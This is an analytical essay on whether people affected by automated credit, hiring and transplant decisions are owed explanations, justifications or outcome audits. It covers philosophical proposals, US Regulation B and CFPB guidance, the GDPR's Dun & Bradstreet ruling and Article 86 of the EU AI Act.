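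Taylor therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, we can object to it without finding out why. She compares this to the philosopher Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than on what misogynists think.

Her first doubt is weaker when someone can run the system, because the bank could resubmit Lucie's file with a higher income. Her doubt about machines' reasons is harder to answer for a system like SmartCredit.

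Outcomes are good evidence of unfairness between groups. An audit could show that the hiring system ranks Black women below similar candidates. But it could not establish that April was turned down for this reason, and a refused borrower could not learn from such an audit what to change. Taylor acknowledges that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would serve each of the purposes she lists.

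### Justification before explanation

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, also think explanation is the wrong demand, but they would replace it with a right to a justification. They argue that understanding a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for trusting it. People reasonably take paracetamol although scientists do not fully understand how it relieves pain, because clinical trials support its use and regulators have approved it. Conversely, nobody should trust a simple rule for allocating organs that weighs all the right factors but reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car, even though everyone can understand it.

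Suppose a system puts a patient, Tom, low on the waiting list for a kidney. To justify his position, Babic and colleagues would consider how much he needs the transplant, how likely it is to succeed and how long he could expect to live afterwards, compared with other patients. They might also insist that race and religion play no part. These are normative reasons, which people can supply by moral argument. Tools such as LIME are supposed to give motivating reasons, the considerations the system acted on, but Babic and colleagues argue that they don't.

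They compare this to the work of an appeal judge. In many appeals in American federal courts, the appeal judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what actually motivated him. The trial judge may be a former prosecutor who tends to favour the police, but the appeal judge reviews only the reasons he gave.

A justification is important when a system allocates medical care, but would make little sense for each automated trade on a stock market. For decisions in between, people could apply for a justification, much as they can appeal. Babic and colleagues think that requiring justifications would expose decision-makers to challenge and make society stop and think. It would also show respect for people like Tom, even if he could do nothing with the answer.

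The sports car example also supports the other side, because we distrust the rule only once we know that the car counts. If a neural network had learned the same penalty, the hospital could still give Tom a flawless account of need and survival rates without finding out that the car counted. Babic and colleagues accept that understanding how a system works can be enough to make someone distrust it. Their requirement that race play no part is also about what the system acts on, so nobody can check it by listing good reasons for the result.

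They sometimes treat motivating reasons as mechanical details. They point out that when a child throws a rock at a window, a parent who asks why does not want to hear how he picked up the rock. That is true, but the parent would want to hear "I was aiming at a wasp," which is also a motivating reason.

### Roles in which people can still explain

Buijsman (2026) argues in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that even someone who cares only about outcomes should often want explanations, because when people have to work with a system, its accuracy is a poor guide to the final decisions. He is responding to those who hold that an opaque system is acceptable in high-stakes settings if it is reliable enough.

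He describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They then saw the output of a system that was right 86% of the time, and they could change their answers. They were right in 53.9% of cases, slightly less often than people who had no system (55.5%). When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

People can also rely on a system too much. In a study by Dell'Acqua, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates with the help of an AI system. Those given a system that was 85% accurate put in less effort and did worse than those given one that was 75% accurate. Making Herbert responsible for the final decision therefore doesn't ensure that he will examine April's application carefully.

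The evidence that explanations would help is mixed. Several studies found that showing people feature weights or counterfactuals hardly improved their decisions. Buijsman argues that these explanations failed to provide understanding, since people who saw them were no better at predicting what the system would do. That is a fair reading, but it leaves only a few studies in favour of explanations. Those studies used explanations designed to make the system's output easier to check, and people relied less on the output when it was wrong.

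Buijsman adds that if April accepted every fact in her file, she could dispute the decision only if she knew the reasoning behind it.

He does not conclude that high-stakes decisions must exclude opaque systems. What matters, he argues, is whether people can explain the decision itself, and he gives three examples of systems that leave them able to:

- A hospital system suggests which tests would reduce the uncertainty about whether a patient has sepsis. The doctors then base the diagnosis on the test results, which they understand.
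- In a breast-screening trial, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, and either could send the patient for further tests. This found more cancers than the usual two radiologists and saved a good deal of work.
- An insurer's system pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee examines all the others without AI assistance, so anyone whose claim fails can get reasons from the person who rejected it.

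Similarly, Herbert's company could use its system only to suggest applicants he might have overlooked, and he could judge each one without seeing a ranking. He could then give April his own reasons for rejecting her.

This seems the best of the proposals for posts with a few dozen applicants. If 5,000 people apply, Herbert can't read every file, and nobody can tell the applicants whose files he doesn't read why the system did not suggest them. The sepsis example has a milder version of this problem. Doctors can explain a diagnosis by citing the tests they ran, but they may not know why the system did not suggest another test that would have changed the diagnosis.

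### Credit refusals in the United States

If Lucie's bank were American, it would have to follow Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under that regulation, a lender that refuses an applicant credit must give the specific principal reasons, either with the refusal or on request. Telling Lucie that she had failed to reach the qualifying score would not be enough.

The regulation's official commentary says that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered or scored, and that giving more than four is unlikely to be helpful. It also describes ways to choose them, such as picking the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. These two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal.

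A complete list of weights would therefore be too long, but listing the few factors that lowered the score most could satisfy the rule. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted. "Length of residence" can be enough, without saying whether Lucie's was too short. But the lender must identify the right factors, and it must disclose a principal reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. If following fans of French film on Twitter was one of the main factors that lowered Lucie's score, the lender would have to tell her.

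The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued guidance on how these rules apply to AI. The law firm Krieg DeVault summarises the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) as saying that lenders that use complex algorithms must still disclose the specific principal reasons for a refusal. A later circular dealt with the sample forms that lenders use to give these reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

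The CFPB said in its Federal Register notice (2025) that it wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance. It also said that it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody's reliance on non-binding guidance was a strong enough reason to keep it. The withdrawals might not be final, it said, but it would not enforce or rely on the guidance while its review continued.

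The withdrawal did not change Regulation B, so lenders that use AI still have to give specific reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) says consumers' lawyers can also keep using the withdrawn interpretations in court. But a regulator that is reducing its enforcement is less likely to check whether the reasons in a notice are the real ones.

The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, with effect from 21 July. None of the three principal changes listed in Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) concerns refusal notices, but one affects Taylor's proposal to focus on outcomes. It removes the provisions that supported liability for disparate impact, which means liability for a practice that harms a protected group disproportionately, whatever the lender intended. A borrower who can show only that a system's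 outcomes are unequal therefore has a weaker case under the regulation, and more need to find out what the lender or its system acted on.

### Two rights in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this is a right to an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

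The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her personal data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

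A list of weights alone would probably fail this test, because the customer could not learn from it whether a higher income would have got her the contract. A counterfactual explanation looks more promising, provided it is accurate and concerns data she can recognise.

The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court had held in an earlier case that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, so Lucie would probably be covered. April might not be, if Herbert really makes up his own mind. Under the argument from responsibility, a person is put in charge for April's benefit, but she may lose this right as a result.

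Article 86 of the EU's AI Act would help to fill this gap. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems for choosing job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness are generally high-risk. The person affected can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Weights might identify some of those elements, but they would not be enough, because April would also need to know whether Herbert had examined her application himself or just accepted the ranking.

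Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for the rest. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains those duties but depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so it is open to dispute whether April could rely on it before December 2027.

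### Actual reasons or good ones

Both Regulation B and the GDPR, as the Court reads it, require an account of what the decision-maker actually did. A lender that refused Lucie because of her taste in films could not comply by pointing out that her late payments would have justified a refusal. Babic and colleagues could reply that the law requires the wrong thing, since their claim is about what it should require.

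Their comparison with appeals does not settle this, because a trial judge writes the reasons for his own decision. A hospital ethics committee that wrote a justification for Tom's place on the list would be giving reasons for a decision it did not make. Appeal judges also sometimes consider motives, and Babic and colleagues acknowledge that a bribe would matter.

In employment discrimination cases, American courts often have to decide whether an employer's stated reason was the real one. If Herbert's company said it rejected April because she lacked experience but then hired a less experienced man, a court could infer that the stated reason was a pretext. April would need evidence about motivating reasons, since the company could offer a sound justification for rejecting almost anyone. A justification is more useful to Tom if his complaint is only that his position does not fit the medical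 criteria, because he can compare the criteria with his condition, whatever happened inside the system.

Even an accurate explanation from a machine may not do what lawyers expect of reasons. In *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), Hofit Wasserman Rozen, Niva Elkin-Koren and Ran Gilad-Bachrach identify four functions of giving reasons in law. Giving reasons leads to better and fairer decisions, supports due process, confirms that a human has exercised judgment, and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. They conclude that explanations given to the people affected by an AI system's decisions fail at the first three or are unsuited to them, because those functions depend on how giving reasons affects a human decision-maker. A judge who must write an opinion may notice a weakness in her argument and change her mind, but SmartCredit's score would not change because the bank sent out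 explanations.

This seems right about human judgment but too pessimistic about due process. If Lucie learns that late payments lowered her score, she can show that the bank's error caused them and ask the bank to decide again. The explanation serves this purpose if it is accurate and someone at the bank can change the decision, even if writing it had no effect on SmartCredit.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think machine explanations do serve the fourth function well, and this worries them. Even a false explanation can make people more willing to accept a decision, and language models are good at writing persuasive explanations. A bank that mainly wanted Lucie to stop complaining could send her a convincing paragraph about her late payments. A right to make the bank rerun her file without the late payments would protect her better.
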